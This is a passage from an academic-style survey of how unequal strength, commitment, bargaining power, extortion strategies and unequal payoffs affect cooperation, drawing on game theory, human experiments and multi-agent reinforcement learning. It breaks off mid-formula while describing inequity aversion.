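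A real difference in strength makes it more natural for the weaker animal to yield, but doesn't always rule out the opposite convention. If the stronger animal wins 75% of fights, it expects 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1 from fighting, so it has no reason to yield. If it wins only 60%, it expects −0.8, so the convention that the stronger animal yields is also stable. Maynard Smith and Parker call this convention paradoxical and think it unlikely in nature. In their model of a waiting contest with unequal stakes, a population that starts by ignoring the inequality can evolve the common-sense convention but not the paradoxical one.

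Both animals must also recognise who is stronger. If each can only estimate this, both may conclude that they are the larger, and then they fight. In another of their models, a contest has several rounds, and losing a round is evidence of being weaker. If the stronger animal wins each round with probability 0.95 or more, an animal that loses the first round should retreat immediately. If the probability is 0.7, an animal should hold out until it loses the third round. When the animals are equal, 72% are prepared to continue to the fourth. A small advantage can therefore lead to a longer contest than a large one.

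The threat behind a convention matters even though animals rarely carry it out. Parker and Rubenstein show in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that either convention is stable only if breaking it would lead to a damaging enough fight.

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, objected that the convention changes how much an animal can lose by fighting. Suppose that only territory holders reproduce, vacant territories are rare and everyone respects ownership. An intruder that retreats then has almost no chance of leaving offspring, so it loses very little even from a fatal injury. As this loss, D, falls towards zero, the intruder should fight, and respect for ownership is no longer stable. Grafen calls this the desperado effect, and it occurs when a convention puts some individuals on the losing side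 for the rest of their lives. Deferring to larger animals can have this effect, but deferring to older ones does not, because the young have something to gain by surviving.

The power-dependent strategy in the snowdrift game avoids this problem because each player is sometimes the stronger one. A player who is always weaker needs another reason to yield, such as the positive payoff for shovelling alone.

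### Committing first

A player can also influence who yields by moving first. In Stackelberg leadership, a leader commits to a move and a follower observes it before choosing. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the value of commitment with this game, in which the leader's payoff comes first:

| Leader's move | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
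| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, playing up earns the leader one point more than playing down, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects up and plays left, so both get 1. If the leader can commit to down first, the follower's best reply is right, and the leader gets 2. The commitment must be binding. A leader who only promised to play down would gain by switching to up, so the follower would ignore the promise and play left.

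The leader can do even better by committing to play down with a set probability. If that probability is slightly more than half, the follower still prefers right, and the leader's expected payoff approaches 2.5 while the follower's falls to about 0.5. Committing to down every time raised the combined payoff from 2 to 3 without reducing the follower's payoff, but randomising leaves the combined payoff at 3 and transfers about half a point from the follower to the leader.

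In the standard economic example, two firms choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output, and production is free. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one commits to producing 6, the other does best by producing 3, and they earn 18 and 9, so the leader gains 2 and the follower loses 7 compared with choosing simultaneously.

When the firms choose prices instead, it is better to move second. Suppose their products are similar but not identical, and each firm sells 28 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If they choose simultaneously, both charge about 9.33 and earn about 174. If one firm leads, it does best by charging 10, and the follower then charges 9.50. The leader earns 175 and the follower earns 180.5, so both earn more than they would by choosing simultaneously, but the follower gains more.

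von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proves that for a class of symmetric games including these two, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. A follower therefore never makes a modest gain while the leader makes a larger one.

Moving first can also be worse than moving simultaneously if it reveals a choice the player needs to keep unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that moves first always loses to a competent opponent who sees the move.

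If both players would rather move second and the rules don't fix the order of moves, each has a reason to wait. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) credits Steg (2015) with showing that a second-mover advantage can produce a war of attrition, in which each player holds out, hoping the other will act first.

The leader's advantage in the output game also depends on what the follower can see. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) discusses an objection by Bagwell (1995), who supposed that the follower receives only a noisy signal of the leader's output. If the follower is already certain what the leader will produce, it treats a surprising signal as noise and doesn't react. The leader can't influence the follower, so it chooses the same output as in simultaneous play (4 in the example above). This holds in every equilibrium where neither player randomises,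 however slight the noise. The 2026 paper uses a different equilibrium concept and recovers the first-mover advantage under certain conditions on the noise.

### When the stronger player does the work

Strength can put a player in a position where it has to act because nobody else will. In the boxed pigs game, a large pig and a small pig share a pen with a lever at one end and a food trough at the other. Pressing the lever releases 10 units of food, and each pig that presses spends effort worth 2. If only the small pig presses, the large pig eats 9 units before the small one gets back. If only the large pig presses, it returns in time to eat 6. If both press, the large pig eats 7. The net payoffs, with the large pig's first, are:

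| | Small pig presses | Small pig waits |
|---|---|---|
| Large pig presses | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Large pig waits | 9, −1 | 0, 0 |

The small pig does better by waiting, whatever the large pig does. The large pig therefore has to choose between pressing, which earns it 4, and getting nothing. It presses, so it does all the work and ends up no better off than the small pig.

The large pig's strength at the trough removes the small pig's incentive to press. If the large pig could commit to waiting and leaving 3 units of food, the small pig would press for a net gain of 1, and the large pig would get 7 instead of 4. The large pig would gain by giving up part of its advantage, but only if the small pig could rely on the commitment.

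A capability advantage can have the same effect. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (2013) describes two students who share the credit for an assignment of ten questions. Each question requires the answer to the previous one, and the students can't exchange work before the deadline. In the only equilibrium, the abler student answers all ten questions, and the weaker student does nothing and gets a payoff of 10. If the weaker student improved enough to do the assignment, there would be a second equilibrium in which this student did all the work and got 9. Improving therefore risks a lower payoff and, in this example, has no benefit.

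*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applies similar reasoning to countries that defend each other. Each ally benefits from the alliance's total defence, whoever pays for it. Suppose an ally values a total of Q units of defence at v ln Q, and each unit costs 1. One more unit is worth about v/Q, so the ally wants to buy more only while Q is below v. If v is 100 for a large ally and 20 for a small one, the large ally buys 100 units. Another unit is then worth only 0.2 to the small ally, so it buys none.

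The alliance also buys too little. Another unit is worth 120/Q to the two allies together, so their combined payoff is highest at 120 units. If fairness means paying in proportion to benefit, the large ally should pay five-sixths of the cost, and by that standard the small ally is exploiting the large one. This example is extreme because it ignores any benefits that an ally keeps to itself and the effect of spending on each country's wealth. Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that larger members of real alliances would bear a disproportionate share of the cost. In NATO's 1964 figures, they found that members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of national income on defence.

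### Dividing a known surplus

The small pig had no need to negotiate. When an agreement requires both players' consent, each player's position depends on its outside option. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked which division would satisfy four conditions:

- The players leave no possible joint gain unused.
- Players in identical positions get identical payoffs.
- The result doesn't depend on the units in which each player's payoff is measured.
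- Removing options that the players would not have chosen doesn't change the result.

Only one rule meets all four. It chooses the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their outside options. Suppose they have 100 to divide, player 1's outside option is 40 and player 2's is 0. If player 1 gets x, the product is

(x − 40)(100 − x)

which is largest at x = 70. Player 1 gets 70 and player 2 gets 30. When players care only about money, the rule amounts to giving each player its outside option plus half the surplus. The surplus here is 60, so player 1 gets 40 + 30 and player 2 gets 0 + 30. Each extra unit on player 1's outside option raises its share by half a unit. As long as the outside options add up to less than 100, the players still agree.

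Rubinstein's alternating-offers model describes how the players reach the agreement, which Nash's solution does not. Player 1 proposes first, and the players then take turns. The version described earlier subtracts a fixed amount from a player's payoff for each round of delay, while another version multiplies the payoff by the player's discount factor.

Let x be the share player 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share player 2 keeps when it proposes. Player 2 will accept an offer now if it is worth at least as much as y a round later, so player 1 offers exactly δ₂y. By the same reasoning, player 2 would offer δ₁x. This gives two equations:

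1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x

Solving them gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. Player 2 accepts the remaining 0.29 immediately, so neither player loses anything to delay, although the amount each would lose by waiting determines the division.

Part of player 1's advantage comes from proposing first. If player 2 made the first offer, player 1 would get 0.9 × 0.71, or about 0.64. If the players could exchange offers very quickly, the order would stop mattering and player 1 would get about 0.68. Patience therefore accounts for most of player 1's lead over an equal split. If player 2 puts no value on the next round (δ₂ = 0), player 1 takes everything, as in the ultimatum game.

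The two models treat outside options differently. Suppose the players are almost equally patient and exchange offers quickly, so each expects about 50 of the 100. If player 1 can leave the negotiation for 40, the option has no effect, because staying is worth more and a threat to leave isn't credible. An option of 60 gives player 1 exactly 60, whereas Nash's rule would give 80. Nash's 70/30 division fits better if player 1 collects its 40 for as long as the players disagree, like a striking worker who takes temporary work. The value of an alternative in bargaining therefore depends on whether using it ends the negotiation.

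### Private information

In both bargaining models, an advantage changes each player's share but doesn't prevent agreement. This result depends on each player knowing what the other will accept.

Suppose player 1 can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer on how to divide 100 and has no outside option. Player 2's outside option is either 0 or 40, and only player 2 knows which. If player 1 offers slightly more than 40, player 2 accepts in either case and player 1 keeps about 60. If player 1 offers almost nothing, player 2 accepts only if its outside option is 0, and player 1 then keeps nearly 100. When the chance of that is 80%, the low offer earns player 1 about 80 on average, so player 1 makes it. One negotiation in five then fails, even though an agreement would have left the two players 60 better off in total.

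Player 2 can't solve the problem by saying that it has an alternative worth 40, because it would say the same if it had none. Delaying agreement may be more convincing. A player with less to gain from agreement loses less by waiting, so only a player with a good alternative may be willing to wait. But waiting uses up some of the surplus.

The outcome also depends on which player has the power to make the offer. If player 2 makes it, every negotiation succeeds, because player 2 knows that player 1 will accept any positive amount. The failures occur when the player with the bargaining power lacks the information. If both players have private information, changing who makes the offer may not prevent these failures. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and the possible valuations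 overlap, no voluntary procedure can complete every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

Maynard Smith and Parker reached a similar conclusion about animals that bluff. A mane can make an animal look larger without making it a better fighter. If opponents can't tell the difference, bluffing spreads through the population. If they can evolve the ability to tell, most populations should end up responding to actual strength, though bluffing can persist where injuries are serious enough that challenging a bluffer is risky.

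### Zero-determinant strategies and extortion

In a repeated game, a player can influence how the payoffs are divided by how it responds to the other's moves, without making an offer. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes Press and Dyson's (2012) discovery that a player in an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can enforce a linear relationship between the two payoffs, whatever the other player does. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies, after a matrix determinant that equals zero in Press and Dyson's proof.

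The donation game shows how this works without the matrix. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, mutual cooperation earns each player 2. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability 0.6 after player 2 cooperates, and always defects after player 2 defects. Over a long game, player 1 then cooperates 0.6 times as often as player 2. If player 2 cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, the average payoffs are:

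- player 1: 3q − 0.6q = 2.4q
- player 2: 3(0.6q) − q = 0.8q

Player 1 earns three times as much as player 2 for any value of q, and it doesn't matter how player 2 decides when to cooperate. The strategy enforces

π₁ − P = χ(π₂ − P)

where π₁ and π₂ are the average payoffs, P is the payoff from mutual defection (zero here) and χ = 3 is the extortion factor. A strategy is extortionate if χ is greater than 1. The baseline is an equal division of the gains over mutual defection.

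Player 2's best reply is to cooperate in every round, since both payoffs rise with q. The table gives the results for four versions of the strategy if player 2 does so:

| Chance that player 1 cooperates after player 2 does | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 13 |

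Each step down the table raises player 1's payoff by 0.2 and lowers player 2's by 0.6. Extortion is therefore a wasteful way to change the division, because player 1 gets more only by withholding help that would give player 2 three times what player 1 gives up. A very high extortion factor also leaves player 2 with little reason to cooperate.

If the game may end after any round, player 1 has less time to correct the payoffs. It has to defect first, and then cooperate with probability 0.6/δ after player 2 cooperates. Since a probability can't exceed 1, δ must be at least 0.6, which agrees with the general formula in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*. A smaller extortion factor requires a higher δ, and player 1 can enforce equal payoffs in this symmetric game only as δ approaches 1.

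A player can also use its control to be generous. Suppose player 1 always cooperates after player 2 cooperates, and cooperates 40% of the time after player 2 defects. Then whenever the players get less than they would from mutual cooperation, player 1 loses three times as much as player 2. As with extortion, player 2 does best by always cooperating, but now both players get 2.

In these examples the rules favour neither player. Player 1 gains its advantage by sticking to its strategy while player 2 adapts, so extortion is a form of leadership. Like Stackelberg leadership, it depends on the other player believing that the leader won't change its strategy.

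Player 2 may have good reasons to resist. When χ = 3, player 2 loses 0.8 per round by refusing to cooperate, while player 1 loses 2.4. If player 1 also adjusts its strategy in response to its payoffs, player 2's refusal may lead player 1 to offer better terms. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation in this way. Player 2 might also be willing to give up 0.8 to avoid an unfair result, just as responders in the ultimatum game reject low offers. Both forms of resistance are less likely to work against a player that can't adapt.

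Results with people are consistent with this. According to *Autocratic strategies for alternating games* (2016), extortion typically does worse than generosity when the extortioner is human but can do better when it is a computer. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* finds that extortion by a computer does better than generosity when games are long and people know they are playing a computer.

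The other player can also try extortion. An extortioner can gain from a compliant partner, but *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) shows that in most of the games it analyses, two extortioners both end up with the baseline payoff. In the donation game, each would have to cooperate 0.6 times as often as the other, which is possible in the long run only if neither cooperates, so both get nothing.

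### Equal or proportional

The extortion factor above has a clear meaning because the game is symmetric, so mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff. In an asymmetric game, the choice of baseline changes which strategies count as extortion.

*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* gives an example in which each player loses 1 by cooperating. Player 1's cooperation is worth 3 to player 2, and player 2's is worth 2 to player 1. Mutual cooperation therefore gives player 1 a net payoff of 1 and player 2 a net payoff of 2, so a "fair" division in the paper's sense has a ratio of 1 to 2.

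If player 1 cooperates in a fraction r of rounds and player 2 in a fraction q, their average payoffs are 2q − r and 3r − q. These are equal when r = 0.75q. Player 1 can enforce equal payoffs by cooperating with probability 0.75 after player 2 cooperates and never after player 2 defects. If the game may end, player 1 starts with defection and raises the probability to 0.75/δ, which requires δ to be at least 0.75. Player 2 can't enforce equal payoffs because it would have to cooperate four-thirds as often as player 1, which is impossible if player 1 always cooperates. Only the player who gets less from mutual cooperation can enforce equal payoffs, by withholding some of its help.

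The payoffs are in the ratio 1 to 2 when r = q. In a very long game, tit-for-tat matches the other player's cooperation rate, so here it enforces proportional rather than equal payoffs. For any δ below 1, however, the game may end before player 1 has responded to player 2's last move, so the match is no longer exact.

Two other standards become possible if the players can pay each other. They could both cooperate and split the total equally, or they could divide it in proportion to the benefits they give, which are 3 and 2. The four standards lead to different results:

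| Standard | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | How the players reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to payoffs under mutual cooperation | 1 | 2 | 3 | Both always cooperate |
| Equal payoffs without side payments | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | Player 1 cooperates in 75% of rounds |
| Equal payoffs with side payments | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Player 2 pays player 1 0.5 per round |
| Proportional to benefits given | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 | Player 2 pays player 1 0.8 per round |

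The first and last standards are both proportional, but player 1 gets less than player 2 under the first, because its partner is less helpful, and more than player 2 under the last, because it is the more helpful partner.

If player 1 enforces equal payoffs, its extortion factor is 1 when the baseline is equality. When the baseline is the 1-to-2 ratio, the factor is 2, because player 1 gets twice as much relative to player 2 as it would under mutual cooperation. With mutual defection as the outside option, Nash's bargaining solution selects payoffs of 1 and 2 if the players can't make side payments and 1.5 each if they can, so it doesn't settle which baseline is right.

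## Experiments with people in unequal positions

The retaliation threshold is calculated for players who care only about their own payoffs. People in experiments also compare themselves with their partners, so an inequality that leaves every threshold unchanged can still reduce cooperation.

### Unequal pay for the same moves

Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, tested such a case. They had 54 students play a Prisoner's Dilemma for 40 rounds, each with the same partner throughout. Nine pairs played a high-paying version, nine played a version in which every payoff was two-thirds as large, and nine played an asymmetric version that combined the two. In the asymmetric version, the payoffs were as follows, with the high-paid player's first:

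| | Low-paid player cooperates | Low-paid player defects |
|---|---|---|
| High-paid player cooperates | 12, 8 | 0, 12 |
| High-paid player defects | 18, 0 | 6, 4 |

Both players have a threshold of 1/2 in all three versions, yet people cooperated 59% of the time in the high-paying version, 70% in the low-paying one and 39% in the asymmetric one. With nine pairs per version, the evidence is fairly weak. The asymmetric pairs cooperated less than the two symmetric groups combined (p = 0.047 in a one-sided test), but the difference from the high-paying version alone was not significant.

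The asymmetric pairs had particular trouble sustaining cooperation. Mutual cooperation lasted more than 20 rounds in seven of the low-paying pairs and four of the high-paying pairs, but in only one asymmetric pair. After a round of mutual cooperation, the low-paid player was the lone defector nine times and the high-paid player twice. After mutual defection, high-paid players tried cooperating again 28 times and low-paid players 11 times. These counts come from only a handful of pairs, so the pattern is tentative.

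A low-paid player may defect to close the gap, since mutual cooperation leaves the two players 4 apart and mutual defection only 2. The pair could close the gap at a lower cost if the high-paid player always cooperated and the low-paid player defected in every fourth round, because both would then average 9. No pair found this solution. In one pair, the players took turns defecting for the last 20 rounds. The high-paid player averaged 9 and the low-paid player 6, less than the 12 and 8 they would have earned by always cooperating. Over the whole experiment, low-paid players earned 73% of what constant cooperation would have paid them and high-paid players earned 67%, compared with 80% to 85% in the symmetric versions. The high-paid players still earned more money, but they lost at least as large a share of their potential earnings.

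Earlier experiments mostly found that unequal payoffs reduce cooperation, according to the review by Beckenkamp and colleagues. When Sheposh and Gallo (1973) tripled one player's payoffs, cooperation fell from 39% to 31%. Low-paid players cooperated 25% of the time and high-paid players 37%. In Croson (1999), cooperation fell from 77.5% to 62.5%, with no significant difference between the two positions. Talley (1974), the most informative of these experiments, varied whether players knew each other's payoffs. Full information increased cooperation when payoffs were equal and reduced it when they were unequal. Knowing a partner's payoffs doesn't change a player's own, so this result suggests that comparing unequal payoffs reduced cooperation.

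The order of moves also affects cooperation. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric payoffs in simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma games*, found that unequal payoffs reduced cooperation when players moved simultaneously. When they moved in sequence, cooperation was highest if the disadvantaged player went first. One possible reason is that the second player decides whether to return the first's cooperation, and an advantaged player doesn't need to refuse in order to catch up.

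### Unequal endowments and productivities

Hauser and colleagues tested the five two-player public goods games for which they had calculated thresholds. They recruited 436 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 203 pairs finished. The players in each pair knew each other's endowment and productivity, and they saw each other's contributions after every round. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, with a 50% chance of another round each time after that.

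| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Pairs | Rounds in which both contributed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 42 | 57% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 42 | 29% |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 40 | 51% |
| Aligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 39 | 58% |
| Misaligned inequality | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 40 | 16% |

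Cooperation under the same 75/25 split of the money was therefore very high or very low, depending on which player had the larger share. Aligned inequality produced the largest surplus, although people were not much more cooperative than under full equality. The two players earned different amounts in that treatment, but the lower earner still made about as much as players with unequal productivities and equal endowments.

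Behaviour differed most among the players with 75 coins. Under aligned inequality, most of them contributed the same *share* of their coins as their partner, so if the partner gave all 25, they gave all 75. Under misaligned inequality, many contributed only the same *number* of coins. In 12% of rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 coins and the richer one also gave 25, a third of what it had. Both responses are forms of reciprocity, but they lead to very different totals. A rich player with low productivity also has a selfish reason to prefer matching amounts, because it gets back only 0.65 of each coin it contributes.

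Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, found a similar disagreement in a threshold game with 558 people. Each player earned a reward of 20 if the pair's contributions reached a target, which the pair could meet if both players gave half of their endowment. About 90% of pairs succeeded when the players were equal or differed only in productivity, but fewer did when endowments were unequal. Suppose one player has 36 coins, the other has 12 and the target is 24. If they give equal shares, they contribute 18 and 6 and end up with 38 and 26. If they give equal amounts, each contributes 12, which is everything the poorer player has, and they end up with 44 and 20. When asked afterwards, participants most often said that equal shares were fair, but only about a quarter of the pairs with unequal endowments settled on them. Pairs succeeded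 more often as the 20 rounds went on, so some early failures were probably failures to coordinate rather than refusals to cooperate.

To check how general the effect of unequal endowments is, Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, pooled data from 24 published experiments with linear public goods games, covering 7,650 participants in groups of three to five. On average, equal groups contributed 58.6% of their endowments and unequal groups 45.6%. Within unequal groups, the rich (those with more than the group's median endowment) contributed 43% and the poor 55%. The poor therefore contributed nearly as large a share as members of equal groups, and most of the drop came from the rich.

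The gap widened as inequality rose. Suchon and Théroude measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same endowment and 0.25 for a 75/25 split between two players. Their statistical model predicts these contributions:

| Gini coefficient | Poor | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 56% | 53% |
| 0.125 | 55% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 41% |
| 0.45 | 51% | 31% |

A dislike of unequal payoffs does not easily explain this pattern, because it should make the rich give a larger share than the poor. Suchon and Théroude instead suggest that people want to match the share that others give but also care about the cost. Giving half of 75 coins costs more than giving half of 25, so the rich give a smaller share. The retaliation threshold is also consistent with this pattern, since the richer player gains less from cooperation when productivities are equal.

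The favoured player thus cooperates less in these games, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemmas the disadvantaged player more often did. This may be because cooperation affects the payoff gap differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, multiplying one player's payoffs widens the gap under mutual cooperation, so the player who is behind has a reason to hold back. In a public goods game with equal productivities, full contributions make the payoffs equal, so the player who is ahead has to give up its lead.

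Most of the variation in inequality in the pooled data is between experiments, so the trend in the table depends on how well the model adjusts for their other differences. Suchon and Théroude excluded experiments on pairs, including the one by Hauser and colleagues. Only about 4% of their observations come from groups whose members got different returns from the public good. The result is good evidence that unequal endowments alone reduce contributions, but it can't show whether matching endowments to productivity prevents this.

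### Bosses and kings

In all of these experiments, the players had the same kinds of moves. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) studied what happens when one player has more kinds of moves than the others. They put 280 undergraduates at two American universities into 70 anonymous groups of four. Each group played a single round of one of six games, and the experimenters could not link decisions to individuals.

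Three of the games were public goods games, in which each player had $10 and every dollar contributed became $3 in a shared fund. The other three had the payoffs of Borah's common-pool game, where the fund starts at $120 and a player keeps a third of what it takes. Both forms offer the same payoffs, and the players' combined payoff ranges from $40 if the fund ends up empty to $120 if it ends up full.

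Each form had three versions. In the equal version, all four players moved at once. The other two had a boss with three "workers" and a king with three "peasants". As in Borah's game, the boss and the king moved last, but only the king could take everything left in the fund.

Suppose the first three players leave a fund of $120 untouched. If the last player also takes nothing, everyone gets $30. A boss who takes the maximum of $30 gets $32.50 and leaves the workers with $22.50 each. A king who takes all $120 gets $40 and leaves the peasants with nothing, so the king gains $10 while the others lose $90 between them.

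Equal groups earned well over the $40 that purely selfish players would have earned. Average payoffs were lower with a boss and lower still with a king. The boss's effect was small, borderline significant in the public goods form (p = 0.05) and indistinguishable from chance when the fund started full (p = 0.71). The king's effect was clear in both forms.

To compare the two forms, Cox and colleagues counted how many dollars each player put into the fund or left there, out of a possible $30. A negative number means that a king kept or took a full $30 share and then took more from the fund. The group payoffs below follow from these averages:

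| Version | Each first mover | Last mover | Average group payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss, fund starts empty | $16.44 | $10.62 | about $80 |
| King, fund starts empty | $15.84 | −$0.63 | about $71 |
| King, fund starts full | $13.41 | −$18.16 | about $55 |

A king therefore reduced the total in two ways. The peasants contributed or left significantly less than players in the equal versions did, and the king then took some of what remained. When the fund started full, kings took an average of about $48 of the $70 that the peasants had left in it, and the group gained less than a fifth of the possible $80 surplus.

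Kings were much gentler when the fund started empty, even though the payoffs were the same and the peasants' behaviour was not significantly different. Cox and colleagues attribute this to reciprocity. When the fund starts empty, everything in it is a gift from the peasants, and a king may feel reluctant to take it. When it starts full, the king sees only what the peasants have removed. This explanation fits the difference between the two forms, but they found no sign in their regression that last movers responded to how much the others had put in or left. After noticing the difference, Cox and colleagues also doubled the number of king groups, to 19 for each form, to make sure it wasn't a fluke. Adding data after looking at the results makes the reported p-values less reliable.

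In *Power Asymmetry in Repeated Play of Provision and Appropriation Games*, Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024) found that unequal power reduced efficiency even in repeated play, where peasants have a chance to retaliate against a king. The harm was again greater when players took from a fund than when they contributed to one. The first movers earned less than the powerful player only when the game involved taking from the fund.

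### Power that makes others cooperate

In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, giving one player the power to replace partners increased cooperation, because partners who could be replaced had a reason to cooperate. The player with this power faced no such threat, and almost half of the players in that position became extortioners, who kept their partners cooperating while cooperating less themselves. This helps to explain why the favoured player received nearly all of the gain.

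Unequal power to punish can also support cooperation. In a 2009 public goods experiment, O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt allowed only one member of each group to pay to reduce the others' earnings. Contributions rose to the same level as when everyone could punish, and the groups earned more. Punishment destroys earnings, so a group benefits from getting the same contributions with less punishment. In a 2010 study by Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, everyone could punish, but some members' punishments were more effective. These groups cooperated and earned as much as equal groups with the same average effectiveness. The strong punishers contributed about as much as the weak ones, punished more and earned more.

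Someone who can dismiss or fine a defector lowers the payoff from defecting. The power to dismiss increases the loss after a defection, which lowers the partner's retaliation threshold. A king can instead take whatever the peasants contribute or leave behind. This lowers their payoff from cooperating, so R is smaller for them and their threshold is higher.

Moving last, by contrast, does little harm on its own. Having a boss who moved last had a small effect, and in the experiment by Ahn and colleagues cooperation was highest when the favoured player moved last. The king, unlike the boss, could also take other people's contributions.

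A power can belong to both categories. A player who can punish defectors can usually punish cooperators too, and might threaten to do so unless they accept a smaller share. The experiments on dismissal and punishment differ from the king games in many other ways, including the number of rounds and group size, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't test it directly. A direct test would keep the game the same and vary only whether the powerful player can take from everyone or only from those who defect.

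### Chance, stakes and time

Most of these experiments assigned the better position at random. Suchon and Théroude found the same widening gap between rich and poor when endowments depended on what participants had done earlier, although people might be expected to accept inequality more readily when the favoured player has earned the advantage. The gap appeared whether or not players could punish each other. Competing for the better position may harm cooperation more than receiving it by chance. In *Evolution of cooperation in the indefinitely repeated…*, people faced a series of joint tasks and contests for power, and cooperation on the tasks broke down when they could choose how much to spend on the contests.

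The sums were small. Hauser's participants earned an average bonus of $1.70 on top of a $1 fee, and the average endowment in the pooled data was worth about $6 in 1998 prices. A king could gain at most $10 by emptying a full fund, so a generous king gave up little. Larger stakes would make generosity more expensive, but they would also give peasants more reason to protect themselves.

The length of a game can also change its result. In the pooled data, greater inequality was not linked to a wider contribution gap in the first round, which suggests that the link develops as people respond to what others give. In the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma of Beckenkamp and colleagues, cooperation fell to 15% by about round 10 and then rose to about 55% by round 33, so stopping after ten rounds would have made inequality look far more harmful to cooperation.

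Those pairs also had to work out an arrangement without speaking. In earlier experiments by Murnighan and King, some players who could exchange messages agreed that the low-paid player would defect at regular intervals while the high-paid player kept cooperating. Players found such agreements hard to discover but rarely broke them.

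## Agents shaped by learning or selection

Unlike people, who bring ideas of fairness into an experiment, a small neural network starts with none and learns its behavior from reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it more reward.

Independent learners each treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment, which leads them to mutual defection in a social dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and both players begin by choosing at random. Cooperating averages 1.5 and defecting averages 2.5, so both learn to defect more often. Once each cooperates only 10% of the time, the averages fall to 0.3 and 1.3, and defecting still yields 1 more. Each player's shift towards defection lowers the other's payoff, but neither learner takes this into account. Cooperating would yield more than defecting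 if the partner reciprocated, but a partner that chooses at random doesn't, so the learners have little chance to discover this.

Language models have social habits from their earlier training, but further training with reward can remove them. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used reward to train several open models on three two-player dilemmas. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's payoff started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. Experiments like this show what behavior an incentive produces under a given learning method, but not how a general-purpose model will act without that training. In this case, the models were more cooperative before the reward training.

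### Building unequal games

Demir and colleagues made unequal versions of two games that take many steps to play. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where coins of both colours appear. An agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Agents cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour. In Harvest, ten agents pick apples, which grow back only if enough apples remain nearby. An agent can also "zap" another to remove it from the game for 25 steps.

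To make rewards unequal, the researchers multiplied them by 1.5 for one agent in Coins and by 0.5 for the other. They did the same for two groups of five agents in Harvest. In Coins, they also changed the penalty for losing a coin to the other agent to 3 for the high-reward agent and 1 for the low-reward agent. They then fixed the number of cooperators and confirmed that defectors still earned more than cooperators of the same type.

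In this version of Coins, independent learners took every coin they could, and their average return fell to zero. Suppose that out of every four coins, each agent takes one of each colour. The high-reward agent gains 3 and loses 3, and the low-reward agent gains 1 and loses 1, so both net zero. If they collected only their own colours, they would earn 3 and 1 from the same four coins. In this game, the returns are unequal only when the agents cooperate, so a training reward that penalises inequality can work against cooperation.

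### Why a penalty on inequality misfires

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues introduced a penalty called inequity aversion, which reduces an agent's training reward when it is behind or ahead of others. The penalty improved cooperation in games between equals. Agents averse to being ahead could sustain cooperation if there were enough of them, while only a few agents averse to being behind were needed, because they punished defectors. An agent that is ahead in a game between equals has probably defected, but in an unequal game it may earn more for the same behaviour.

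The comparison uses a running total of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards count for less. With N agents, the penalty at each step is

α/(N − 1) × (sum of the others' leads over the agent) + β/(N − 1) × (sum of the agent's leads over the others)

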